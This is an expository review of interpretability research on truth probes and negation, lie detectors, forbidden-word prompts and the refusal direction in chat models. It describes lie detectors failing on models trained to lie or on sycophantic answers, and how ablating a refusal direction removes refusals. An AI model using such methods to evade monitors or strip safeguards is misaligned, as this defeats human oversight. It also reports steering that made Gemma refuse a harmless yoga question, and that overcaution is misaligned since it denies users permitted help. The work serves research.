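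Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt two of these methods, CCS and the one by Azaria and Mitchell, on Meta's LLaMA 30B. Probes trained on labelled statements about other topics classified 81 to 83% of scientific facts correctly. On negated versions of those facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", they got only 37 to 41% right. Guessing would give about 50%, so the probes mistook true for false, or false for true, more often than not. After the researchers added the original scientific facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53 and 60%.

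CCS reached 50 to 57%, even though its training loss was close to zero. A probe can make both terms of the loss zero by answering 1 to every sentence without a "not" and 0 to every sentence with one. Two of the three probes that Levinstein and Herrmann examined in detail had learned roughly this, with average outputs of at least 0.97 for affirmative sentences and below 0.04 for negated ones. Burns and colleagues had tried to prevent this by standardising the activations of the two groups separately. Levinstein and Herrmann also did this, but it didn't solve the problem. However, the probes in their detailed results were small neural networks, which can pick up differences that remain after standardising.

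### Two directions instead of one

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler offered an explanation for the reversal in *Truth is Universal* (2024). In several Llama and Gemma models, they found that affirmative statements separate into true and false along one direction and negated statements along another. Two underlying vectors account for both:

activation ≈ mean + τ·g + τ·p·s

Here τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *p* is the statement's polarity, +1 if it is affirmative and −1 if it is negated. The vector *g* is a general truth direction, and *s* is a polarity-sensitive truth direction. Each group of statements has its own mean, which accounts for the topic and the effect of the word "not" on its own.

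The product τ·p is +1 whenever the statement would be true with any "not" removed. "Paris is in France" gives 1 × 1, and "Paris is not in France" gives (−1) × (−1), which is also 1. So *s* tracks whether Paris is in France, while *g* tracks whether the sentence as a whole is true.

For affirmative statements *p* is 1, and the formula reduces to mean + τ(g + s). Subtracting the average false activation from the average true one therefore gives a multiple of g + s. A probe that uses this direction gives an affirmative statement the score τ|g + s|², which always has the right sign. The activation of a negated statement is mean + τ(g − s), so its score is

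τ(g − s)·(g + s) = τ(|g|² − |s|²)

If *s* is longer than *g*, this has the wrong sign for every negated statement. If they are equally long, the score is zero and the probe can only guess. The result doesn't depend on the angle between *g* and *s*, because the two cross terms cancel. With g = (1, 0) and s = (0, 2), the scores are:

| Statement | True? | Activation minus mean | Score along g + s | Score along g |
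| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paris is in France | yes | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Italy | no | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Italy | yes | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France | no | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The probe trained on affirmative statements gets both negated statements wrong. If *s* were only (0, 0.5), "Paris is not in Italy" would score 0.75 and the same training would produce a probe that works.

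Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements avoids the problem, because the average of *g* + *s* and *g* − *s* is *g*. Bürger and colleagues' classifier, Training of Truth and Polarity Direction (TTPD), uses both kinds. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how TTPD estimates one direction for truth and another for whether a sentence contains "not", then classifies each statement by its position along the two. *Truth is Universal* reports 94% accuracy on simple statements. TTPD also distinguished lies from honest answers by Llama 3 8B in more realistic scenarios with 95% accuracy, compared with 79% for an ordinary linear probe and 73% for CCS.

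*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) found a strong reversal in a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. It scored each direction by AUC, the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means every true statement scores below every false one. A direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction *g* had an AUC of 0.954 on the negated ones. The truth directions for affirmative and negated statements, *g* + *s* and *g* − *s*, had a cosine of −0.415. If *g* and *s* are perpendicular, *s* is about 1.6 times as long as *g*.

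Vicidomini also searched a mix of affirmative and negated sentence pairs for the direction in which the members of a pair differed most, without labelling which sentences were negated. The resulting direction was nearly parallel to *s* (cosine 0.96) and nearly orthogonal to *g* (0.16), as the formula predicts when *s* is the longer vector. A method that looks for the most prominent difference between true and false sentences can therefore track whether the statement being negated is true.

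### Depth and model size

The relative lengths of *g* and *s* change from layer to layer. Poulis and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", then tested the probes on negated versions. From layer 4 onward, the probes were almost perfect on new affirmative statements, but in layers 4 to 10 their AUC on negated ones was about 0. In the middle layers, the probes began to classify both kinds well.

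They also measured each direction's share of the truth-related variation in the activations. At layer 7, *s* accounted for about 38% and *g* for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about a third, and in later layers *g* accounted for more than *s*. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction account describes a transition inside the model rather than a fixed property of how it represents truth.

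They also say that probes in the early layers primarily capture sentence polarity. That is not quite right, because "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" have the same position along *s*, so *s* cannot distinguish affirmative sentences from negated ones. The early layers more likely register that Paris and France belong together, with the effect of "not" on the truth of the sentence appearing later. This timing roughly fits the path described in the previous section, where middle layers of the base version of the same model carry information about "not Y" to the last position.

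Depth does not explain the failures that Levinstein and Herrmann found, because they probed the final layers of LLaMA 30B. The model itself probably matters too. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that simple probes are good enough, and that weaker models lack a consistent truth direction for the probes to find. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions:

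| Model | Topics on which the probes carried over to negated statements |
| --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 0 of 6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruction-trained | 6 of 6 |

This test was easy to pass, because any AUC above 0.5 counted as success. They also used only one layer per model, and for Llama 3.1 8B that was layer 12, where *g* and *s* are about equally strong. A later layer might have given better results. Still, a comparison of Llama 2 models quoted in *How well do truth probes generalise* also found that truth probes carry over better in larger models.

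A probe trained on both affirmative and negated statements works very well in a newer model, Qwen3-32B. *Social Priors* (2026) estimated the direction *g* from statements about cities, Spanish–English translations, and the negations of both. Its AUC was 1.0 among affirmative statements and 1.0 among negated ones. The same direction had an AUC of 0.94 to 1.00 on 200 new statements in each of 15 models, and fine-tuning did not degrade it. Despite these high AUCs, the median detection rate was only 50% at a threshold that allowed 1% false positives.

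### Other logical forms

Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on single statements also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or" in Llama 3.1 8B, though on three topics they did noticeably better with "and". Poulis and colleagues found that probes generalised poorly when the model had to count. A probe trained on two-city statements like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" had an AUC of only 0.57 on lists of five cities. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the activations contained usable information about truth, but along a different direction from the one that worked for two cities. Similarly, probes trained on equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three.

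Even a short instruction can change the truth direction. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a statement, the truth direction for simple facts in the early and middle layers became almost perpendicular to the one without the question. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma compared truth directions with and without added context in four models. The two directions were roughly perpendicular in early layers but closer together in the middle ones.

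Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested Llama 3.3 70B on definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts about fiction, and ethical behaviour. A probe trained on any one of these worked on the others. But the probes had an AUC of only about 0.55 when the model changed its answer to agree with a user or was prompted to pretend to be dishonest. A probe trained on all the kinds of material together did well on every one. So, as with negation, a probe can fail on new material even when a more general direction exists.

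### Truth in conversation

A lie detector would have to work in conversations, where a false statement may come well before the end. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, wrote short conversations around affirmative and negated statements for Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B. Probes trained on the bare statements worked quite well when the conversation ended with the lie, but poorly when small talk followed it. TTPD failed in a similar way. Ending each conversation with a fixed request to judge whether it contained a lie helped considerably. A request to count letters also helped, though less, so part of the benefit came from making all the endings alike.

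Negation is only one way to separate truth from something that usually accompanies it. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, including Bürger, 2026) tested others. In one test, a model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer appears as "(13)", which breaks the formatting rule, and the wrong answer as "[11]", which follows it. A second test made the false answer more probable, and a third had the model play a character with a false belief. All eight existing probes failed at least one test on models of 27 to 70 billion parameters. A new probe passed all three after training on simple facts, including answers that conflicted with an instruction.

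*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) explains why such failures need not mean that the model no longer represents the truth. If the prescribed answer is always true in the probe's training examples, the probe may learn to detect the prescribed answer instead of the true one, even though the model's activations still distinguish them.

Detecting lies remains a problem in larger models. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors on 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When a prompt induced the lying, all four worked better on more capable models. But the three that relied on activations or output probabilities did much worse on models that Cooney had trained to lie.

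### Near in content, opposed in truth

Under the formula, a statement and its negation can be close together and still have opposite truth values. In the example with *g* = (1, 0) and *s* = (0, 2), "Paris is in France" is at (1, 2) and "Paris is not in France" is at (−1, 2), so they differ only along *g*. The distance between them is 2, while "Paris is not in France" is 4 away from "Paris is in Italy", which is also false. Similarly, in an early layer, a false negated statement is closer to the true statement it negates than to another false statement.

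In a later layer, *g* might be (2, 0) and *s* (0, 1). "Paris is in France" is then at (2, 1), "Paris is not in France" at (−2, 1) and "Paris is in Italy" at (−2, −1). Now the two false statements are closer to each other than either is to the true one. The cosine between "Paris is in France" and its negation can still be high because they share subject matter, as in the earlier example of X and "not X".

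The model may not use *g*, even though a probe can read it. When Ying and colleagues steered Llama 3.3 70B along the direction that worked for all their kinds of truth, the model became slightly worse at preferring correct answers. Steering along directions specific to one kind of truth improved its preferences. Bürger acknowledges in a discussion of the paper that *g* could be a combination of other features rather than something basic to the model.

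The causal evidence for polarity is stronger. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2026) gave models an assumption such as "John did not visit PlaceA" and asked whether "John visited PlaceA" must be true, must be false, or cannot be determined. The answer is "false", but if the claim is about PlaceB, the assumption is irrelevant and the answer is "cannot be determined". To solve the task, a model has to check whether the two sentences describe the same event and whether they have the same polarity, meaning that both affirm the event or both deny it.

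The researchers looked for a 64-dimensional part of the activation that carries the polarity of the claim. They copied this part from one prompt into another, left the rest unchanged, and checked whether the answer changed as it would if only the polarity had changed. In the control test where each model did worst, it did so in 88% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 77% for Phi-4 Mini. For the polarity of the assumption, the corresponding figures were 70% and 68%. So these models represent polarity and the event at least partly separately, and they use polarity to compare two sentences. The experiment did not test whether they use it in the same way to judge a sentence against facts learned in training. The researchers also chose these two models because they were good at the task, whereas four of the seven models they tried scored below 60% when the assumption and the claim described different events.

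## What happens inside a model told not to mention something

A prompt that forbids something has to name or describe it. "Do not mention knives" puts "knives" into the model's input, so the model's activations are bound to contain some trace of the concept. It is less obvious how long the concept stays active once the model starts writing, whether it shapes the output, and whether the prohibition can make the forbidden word more likely. Developers who try to keep a chatbot off a subject sometimes call this the pink elephant problem.

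Another name, the white bear effect, comes from psychology. In 1987, Daniel Wegner and his colleagues reported that asking people not to think about a white bear can make them think about it more. A common explanation is that people have to check whether they are thinking about the bear, and the check brings it to mind.

A concept that a prompt forbids will almost certainly be more active in a language model than one the prompt never names, because the word appears in the prompt. To show that the prohibition itself adds to this activity, a study has to compare the prompt with one that mentions the same word without forbidding it.

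### Probing for the forbidden concept

Ramnauth and Scassellati chose 17 concepts, covering subjects such as weapons, religion and fraud as well as white bears. They wrote 136 prompts related to these concepts and gave each one in five versions:

| Version | Text added to "Describe an arctic environment." |
| --- | --- |
| Absent | none |
| Mentioned | Include white bear in the description. |
| Forbidden by name | Do not mention white bear. |
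| Forbidden by description | Do not mention or allude to a large white mammal living in arctic regions. |
| Unrelated prohibition | Do not mention flowers. |

They trained linear probes for each concept at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, using separate sentences such as "The white bear walked across the frozen landscape" and "The seal rested beside the frozen shoreline". They then applied the probes to the five versions of each prompt. A score near 1 means the probe detects the concept.

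The concept usually scored highest when the prompt asked for it, somewhat lower when the prompt forbade it, and much lower when it was absent. This order also held in two other models when the prompt forbade the concept only by description:

| Model | Absent | Forbidden by description | Mentioned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
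| Gemma 7B | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.71 |

Ramnauth and Scassellati conclude that forbidden concepts persist inside the model. They say their results did not consistently support the stronger version of the white bear effect, in which forbidding a concept makes it more active than asking for it.

### How much comes from the words in the prompt

Even the weaker claim of persistence is hard to assess, because many of these scores come from activations averaged over every token, including the forbidden word. A probe that detects white bears in ordinary sentences will also detect "white bear" in "Do not mention white bear".

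Another of their analyses, which used only the positions of the concept's own tokens, gives an idea of how much this matters. At layer 0, before the model has done any processing, the vector at each position depends only on the token there. The probes already gave an average of 0.80 whether the prompt asked for the concept or forbade it, compared with 0.22 when it was absent. The gap between forbidden and absent was 0.583 at layer 0, rose to 0.81 at layer 4, and was 0.588 at the last layer. Processing therefore has some effect, but the word's starting vector is enough to produce a gap about as large as the final one.

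Reading only the last token of the prompt should be a better test, since attention would have to carry the concept to that token. The largest gap was at layer 3, where the concept scored 0.67 when it was forbidden and 0.39 when it was not mentioned. But it scored only 0.37 at that layer when it was requested, so the probe cannot be measuring how active the concept is.

The likely explanation is word order. In the published examples, the prohibition ends with "white bear", while the request ends with "in the description". The last position is therefore on or next to the forbidden word, but several words away from the requested one. In deeper layers, where word order should matter less, the score for the forbidden concept declined while the score for the requested one stayed high. If anything, this suggests that a prohibition makes the concept fade at the position where the model starts writing.

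Forbidding a white bear by description avoids the name, but "a large white mammal living in arctic regions" still contains most of what distinguishes the animal. In Mistral, the gap between this version and the absent one was largest at layer 0, where the model has not yet combined the words into a description. So the probes must be responding at least partly to individual words such as "white" and "mammal". It would be fairer to compare this version with a request for a large white arctic mammal, but none of the five versions is one.

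### Attention and the model's wording

Ramnauth and Scassellati expected the model to give more attention to a forbidden concept than to a requested one. On average it gave slightly less, about 1.0% compared with 1.2%. Some heads in the middle layers gave the forbidden concept more, including one in layer 14 where the difference was 6.8 percentage points. However, Ramnauth and Scassellati picked out this head because it had the largest difference among about a thousand, and the different word order could also affect attention.

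They also tested whether the concept leaks into what the model writes, as when a kitchen description that avoids knives drifts towards chopping boards. For this they measured how similar in meaning each output was to the concept:

| Version of the prompt | Similarity to the concept | Outputs that name the concept | Outputs analysed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Absent | 0.275 | 10.0% | 408 |
| Mentioned | 0.395 | 48.3% | 408 |
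| Forbidden by name | 0.284 | 0% | 375 |
| Forbidden by description | 0.282 | 0% | 380 |
| Unrelated prohibition | 0.299 | 12.3% | 408 |

In matched comparisons, forbidding the concept by name raised the similarity by 0.012 over a prompt that left it out, about a tenth of the effect of asking for it. Ramnauth and Scassellati interpret this as leakage. But forbidding an unrelated thing, such as flowers, raised the average by 0.024, which makes it hard to attribute the smaller rise to the forbidden concept.

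The researchers excluded outputs that named the forbidden concept but kept such outputs in the unrelated condition, so the two prohibitions are not perfectly comparable. The exclusion also makes the 0% figures uninformative. The analysis of concepts forbidden by name is missing 33 of the 408 outputs. If all 33 are missing because they named the concept, the model named it in about 8% of outputs, not much lower than the 10% for prompts that never mentioned it.

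Some concepts, including "knife", "password" and "self-harm", showed more drift than others. When the prompt forbade self-harm, for example, the model often wrote about crisis management and psychiatric care. It might have done so even without the ban, since the prompts describe situations where the concept would naturally come up.

### Copying a sentence without thinking about aquariums

A cleaner way to look for a forbidden concept is to measure activations at words unrelated to it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with nine of Anthropic's Claude models. He gave a model a sentence to write out and told it either to think or not to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", while writing. He had already derived a vector for each word from the model's activations when it was about to talk about that word. At each token of the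 copied sentence, he measured the cosine similarity between that word's vector and the model's activation.

Every model represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to, but most models told not to think about it still represented it more strongly than the baseline. Since the copied sentence has no connection with aquariums, attention must have carried the concept there from the instruction. This is much better evidence that the concept persists than a probe applied to the forbidden word itself.

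The forbidden concept can be present in the model without affecting the next word. In Claude Opus 4.1, the concept's strength returned to the baseline by the last layer, while in the older Claude 3 models it stayed above it. Lindsey suggests that the older models were closer to saying the word.

The difference between "think" and "don't think" depended mainly on the instruction, not on the negative word. The statements "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums" produced a much smaller difference or none. Lindsey's baseline consisted of the vectors for other words, which the instructions did not mention. The comparison therefore shows that a forbidden concept remains active, but not that forbidding it makes it more active than just mentioning it would.

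### Comparing a prohibition with a plain mention

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, repeated the copying task with newer Claude models and included the missing comparison. They used the Jacobian lens, which ranks words by how strongly an activation disposes the model to say them, immediately or later.

The tool measures how a small change in the residual stream at layer *l* affects the final residual stream at the same position and all later ones. It averages this effect over positions and about a thousand texts to get a matrix:

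J(l) = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_l(t), for t′ ≥ t

The researchers multiply an activation by J(l) and then apply the model's output step. The logit lens is the special case in which J(l) leaves the vector unchanged. It works well in late layers but often gives meaningless words in earlier ones.

In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. In the middle of "crookedly", the top word in several layers was "orange", although the model wrote nothing about fruit. To test this more widely, the researchers gave models a category to think about or some mental arithmetic to do. They counted how often the target word came first at any layer and position in the copied text, using five to eight wordings for each kind of instruction:

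| What the prompt contains | How often the target comes first |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing about the target | Almost never |
| An instruction to concentrate on it | On most trials |
| A mention with no instruction | Slightly less often than with an instruction to concentrate |
| "Whatever you do, do not think about X" | About as often as with a plain mention |
| "X is irrelevant to this task" | Much less often than with a plain mention |

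Forbidding the thought therefore made little difference in either direction. The concept was far more active than when the prompt didn't mention it, but a plain mention was enough to produce that effect. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of this research for general readers, compares the prohibition only with an instruction to think about the concept and with no mention. It correctly concludes that telling Claude to avoid a thought partly brings it to mind, but omits that mentioning the thought does so too.

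The concept was less active when the prompt called it irrelevant than when the prompt forbade it, even though both kinds of instruction name it. A concept's activity therefore does not depend only on whether the word is in the prompt. The copying task fixes the output in advance, so it cannot show whether "knives are irrelevant here" also keeps knives out of a kitchen description better than "do not mention knives" does.

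The Jacobian lens also captures only part of what a model represents. It has entries only for single tokens, and the components it identifies account for at most 10% of the variation in activations. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues showed models some JavaScript and told them to imagine it was Python. The word "python" rose sharply in the lens, but a probe for Python code, restricted to the rest of the activation, barely responded, although it did respond to real Python code. So an instruction about what to think may change the concepts a model is ready to put into words while leaving most of its representation of the text unchanged.

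A further experiment tested 40 concepts. When the researchers told Claude not to think about a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, the lens showed that concept somewhere in the copied sentence on nearly every trial. It also showed words beginning with "fail" on 93% of trials and "damn" on 82%. Neither appeared on any trial when the researchers told Claude to think about the concept. In the base version of the model, the rates were 17% and 30%.

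Gurnee and colleagues tentatively suggest that the model registers its failure to avoid the thought. But the words could equally be a response to the instruction, since people who write "don't think about it" often go on to describe failing. Comparing trials where the concept appears with trials where it doesn't could test this, but with these prompts the concept appeared in almost every trial.

### A concept can help the model avoid it

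Ramnauth and Scassellati left open whether a persisting concept helps a model comply or merely accompanies compliance. Gurnee and colleagues tested a similar question by removing the concept. They wrote sentences that imply a country or other item without naming it, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked the model to name either the country described or a different one, and kept 63 items on which it did well at both tasks.

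The researchers then removed the component of the activations along the Jacobian lens direction for the implied answer, here "France". Removing it late in the model, at 75 to 92% of its depth, made the model less likely to say "France" in answer to either question. When they removed it earlier, at 38 to 54% of its depth, the model could still name France when asked to, but it became about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to name a different country. Removing another concept of the same kind had a much smaller effect.

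In this task, the model uses an early representation of France to avoid outputting "France". A probe that detects a forbidden concept could therefore be detecting part of the mechanism that keeps that concept out of the answer. This fits the earlier account of negated questions, in which a model has to retrieve "Madrid" before it can exclude it.

The experiment tests a prohibition prompt only indirectly. The model had to work out the excluded answer itself, and it could answer with any other country. A model told to describe a kitchen without mentioning knives has to keep avoiding a word for much longer. The fivefold increase also starts from a low rate, because the researchers selected items on which the model rarely failed.

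### Does the forbidden word become more likely?

*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B, for rebound in the probability they give to a forbidden word. It used 5,000 prompts built from templates. A typical prompt asks for a text about farm animals, adds "Do not mention sheep" and continues with a sentence about cows and pigs. The researchers varied the length of this continuation from 0 to 1,024 tokens and measured the probability of "sheep" as the next word.

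Mann and colleagues report rebound in eight of the nine models. It appeared immediately after the prohibition and was usually strongest when the continuation was about the same topic. Continuations that were grammatical but had little content produced less rebound, and repetition of the surrounding text produced the least. GPT-OSS-20B showed very little rebound or the opposite effect. They suggest that this could be due to its architecture or to training on a larger share of synthetic data.

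What counts as rebound here depends on the baseline, and they used two. Their main measure compares the forbidden word's probability after a continuation of a given length with its average probability after the longest continuations:

Δs = log₂ p(word after this continuation) − average log₂ p(word after the longest continuations)

If the probability of "sheep" is 1 in 1,000 just after the prohibition and 1 in 64,000 after a long text, Δs is 6 bits. Mann and colleagues assume that the long text weakens the prohibition enough to reveal the word's natural probability. But the long text also puts the mention of "sheep" and the request to write about a farm further back in the context, which should make "sheep" less likely whether or not the prompt forbids it. A continuation about cows and pigs would make "sheep" more likely even if the prohibition had no effect.

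The other measure compares the prompt with a neutral one of the same length that leaves out the prohibition. This controls for length but not for the mention of "sheep", because the neutral prompt never contains the word. A model that had learned only that recently used words tend to recur would show rebound on both measures.

### The comparison that would isolate "do not"

Separating the effect of the mention from that of the prohibition requires a third prompt, such as "Here is a word: sheep", with the word at the same distance from the end. The following invented numbers show why this matters:

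| Prompt | log₂ probability of "sheep" |
| --- | --- |
| Does not contain "sheep" | −14 |
| Mentions "sheep" without an instruction | −9 |
| Forbids "sheep" | −11 |

The prohibition raises the word's probability by a factor of eight (3 bits) compared with the prompt that does not contain the word. That would count as rebound on the measure used by Mann and colleagues. But the prohibition lowers the probability by a factor of four (2 bits) compared with the plain mention. In this example, "do not" reduces the effect of mentioning the word but is too weak to cancel it. The prohibition itself would cause rebound only if it made the word more likely than the plain mention does.

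A complete test would also include an instruction to mention sheep and a prohibition of some other farm animal. The other prohibition would show how much a prohibition changes the probabilities regardless of what it forbids, an effect that mattered in Ramnauth and Scassellati's leakage results.

Nobody seems to have run this full comparison on next-word probabilities. The closest evidence is the copying experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, in which "do not think about X" left X about as active as simply mentioning it did. Much of the reported rebound is therefore plausibly due to the mention of X itself, although the two studies used different models and measured different things.

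The choice of models also makes the results hard to interpret. GPT-2, Pythia, OPT, Bloom and GPT-NeoX are base models, so they treat "Do not mention sheep" as text to continue rather than an instruction to follow, and a text that mentions sheep may well do so again. Even the instruction-trained models had to continue a template instead of answering a user.

A word can also remain very unlikely after its probability rises by many bits. A rise from one in a billion to one in a million is about 10 bits, but the model would still almost never write the word. Mann and colleagues acknowledge that they measured probabilities, not complete responses.

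They also report that rebound lasts longer in models that distinguish more sharply between neutral and negative statements about a concept, with a correlation of about 0.44, and suggest that richer representations of meaning may be harder to control. If each of the nine models counts as one data point, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance.

### Components that raise and lower the word

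Mann and colleagues turned off the attention heads of Llama 3 8B Instruct one at a time to find which ones cause the rebound. Most of the model's 1,024 heads, spread across 32 layers, had almost no effect on the forbidden word. Typically, 15 to 20 heads accounted for at least 80% of the total rebound. The strongest heads changed the word's score by up to 4 logits in either direction.

The attention heads that lowered the score of "sheep" most were around layers 8 to 13, and those that raised it most were around layers 12 to 17. Mann and colleagues describe this as the model first trying to obey and then partly reversing course. This interpretation goes beyond the evidence, because they did not check whether the heads that raise "sheep" also do so after a plain mention of the word or a request to write about sheep. If they do, they repeat or associate words from the prompt, much like the shortcut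 heads that interfere with negation in the closely related Llama 3.1 8B.

The heads that lower a word's score also need testing on text that doesn't forbid the word. McDougall and colleagues studied the best-known example of copy suppression, head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small, and found that in ordinary text it lowers the score of a word that has already appeared and that earlier layers have made likely. Mann and colleagues describe this head as reducing the probability of forbidden words, and cite copy suppression as a mechanism that could counteract rebound. Such a head would lower the score of "sheep" after "Do not mention sheep", but it could do the same after "Sheep live on farms".

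*Forbidden Facts* (Wang et al., 2023) gives more direct evidence about prohibition. The researchers asked the chat version of Llama 2 to complete factual statements while forbidding it to use the correct answer. They divided the model into more than 1,000 components and found that about 35 were enough to account for the suppression, while others still promoted the forbidden answer. Many of the 35 followed heuristics that do not always work, and together they did not form a single mechanism for obeying prohibitions.

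These results suggest that a forbidden word's score depends on the balance between components that raise it and components that lower it, as with negated questions. They also explain how a word can be easy to detect inside a model that never writes it. It remains unclear how many of these components respond to the prohibition and how many would do the same thing without it.

### Telling, blocking and editing

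A forbidden word usually becomes rarer in what a capable model writes, whatever happens to the word's internal score. Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Say It!* with Taboo, a party game in which a player describes a target word without using the related words listed on a card. They used 194 Italian cards and two models, Gemma 3 4B and GPT-OSS-20B. A description broke the rules if it contained a forbidden word, another form of one, or the target word.

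The researchers compared three ways of keeping the words out. In the first, they listed the words in the prompt and told the model not to use them. In the second, they blocked the words as the model chose each token, either by ruling out all related tokens in advance or by backing up whenever the model wrote a forbidden word. In the third, they didn't show the model the list, and instead edited its activations to weaken the forbidden concepts. The table gives the share of descriptions that obeyed the rules.

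| Method | Gemma 3 4B | GPT-OSS-20B without reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No restriction | 34.0% | 24.7% |
| Prohibition in the prompt | 91.2% | 72.2% |
| Blocking tokens in advance | 98.5% | 82.5% |
| Blocking words during writing | 96.4% | 82.0% |
| Editing activations | 55.7% | not tested |

The prohibition lists all the forbidden words, while the unrestricted prompt contains none of them. The second row is far higher than the first in both models, so naming and forbidding the words did not make the models write them more often overall. The small shifts in probability that Mann and colleagues measured may still occur, but they need not lead to more use of the forbidden word.

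Although GPT-OSS-20B was the exception to the rebound results, it broke the rules on more than a quarter of the cards when it had to answer immediately. When it could write out its reasoning first, its compliance rose from 72.2% to 97.4%, and it no longer used any forbidden word in its exact form.

Blocking tokens changes only what the model can write, not what it represents. Most of the remaining failures under this method were descriptions that gave away the target word, which the researchers had neither blocked nor told the models to avoid. Blocking in advance can also be very crude. One card listed the Italian phrase "per la miseria" as forbidden, and because "per" and "la" are common words, the method blocked 2,171 tokens, including ordinary prepositions.

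Candussio and colleagues edited the activations using a sparse autoencoder at layer 29 of Gemma, about 85% of the way through the model. For each forbidden word, they found the latent that responded most strongly to it in the sentence "The forbidden word is ...". They averaged the vectors of these latents and steered the model away from the average. This raised compliance from 34.0% to 55.7%, a much smaller gain than telling the model what to avoid produced.

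This result does not rule out editing. If a card has five forbidden words and their vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the average vector pushes against each word only a fifth as strongly as that word's own vector would. The edit also comes late in the model, and a latent that responds to a word may not be the one that causes the model to write it.

The descriptions also differed in how useful they were. People guessed the target from 38% of the descriptions written with blocking, 31% with edited activations and 23% under a prohibition. Candussio and colleagues think a prohibition makes models overly cautious, so they avoid informative words related to the forbidden ones. This would be the opposite of the drift towards chopping boards in the kitchen example. But each percentage is based on only about 30 to 60 guesses, so the differences could be due to chance.

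In Taboo, as in the other experiments with prohibition prompts, the input contains the forbidden word or a description of it. Cywiński and colleagues (2025) avoided this complication in *Towards Eliciting Latent Knowledge from LLMs with Mechanistic Interpretability* by training models to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it, using training examples and prompts that did not contain the word. They could still recover the word from the models' activations with the logit lens and sparse autoencoders. A hidden word can therefore be readable inside a model even when the prompt does not contain it, although a model trained to hint at a word obviously needs to represent it.

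## The refusal direction, and whether there is only one

Chat models are trained to refuse some requests even when the prompt doesn't prohibit anything, so the source of these refusals must lie in the models' weights. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and found in each a single direction that controls whether the model refuses.

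### Finding the direction

They used a method called difference-in-means, the same subtraction that gives a truth direction. They ran each model on 128 harmful requests, such as how to break into a secured location, and 128 harmless ones, such as naming two benefits of going to college. They recorded the residual stream after each request, before the model began its answer. If μ is the average activation for the harmful requests and ν is the average for the harmless ones, the refusal direction is

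r = μ − ν

This vector points from the average harmless activation to the average harmful one, and its length is the distance between them.

The subtraction gives a different vector at each place in the network. Arditi and colleagues chose among these vectors by their effect on behaviour rather than by what they represent. They kept the one that best controlled refusal on a separate set of requests while barely changing how the model responded to harmless ones.

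They tested the direction by steering and by directional ablation. Steering here means adding *r* to an activation *x*. Directional ablation subtracts the part of *x* that lies along *r*, which gives x − (r̂·x) r̂, where r̂ is *r* scaled to length 1. Suppose that activations have only two coordinates, and that harmful requests average (4, 5) and harmless ones (1, 1). Then *r* is the difference, (3, 4), which has length 5, so r̂ is (0.6, 0.8).

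| Request | Activation | Component along r̂ | After adding r | After removing the component |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless | (1, 2) | 2.2 | (4, 6) | (−0.32, 0.24) |
| Harmful | (5, 5) | 7 | (8, 9) | (0.8, −0.6) |

Adding *r* moves the harmless request's activation close to the harmful average. Removing the component along r̂ from both requests' activations prevents later layers from using that direction to tell the requests apart. But the activations still differ in the perpendicular direction, and the model could use that difference.

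### Testing whether it is sufficient and necessary

If the direction is sufficient for refusal, adding it should make a model refuse harmless requests. Arditi and colleagues tested this on 100 requests of a kind the models normally answer, and adding the direction induced refusals. With the direction added, Gemma 7B replied to a request for three health benefits of yoga that it could not provide this information because yoga can be dangerous.

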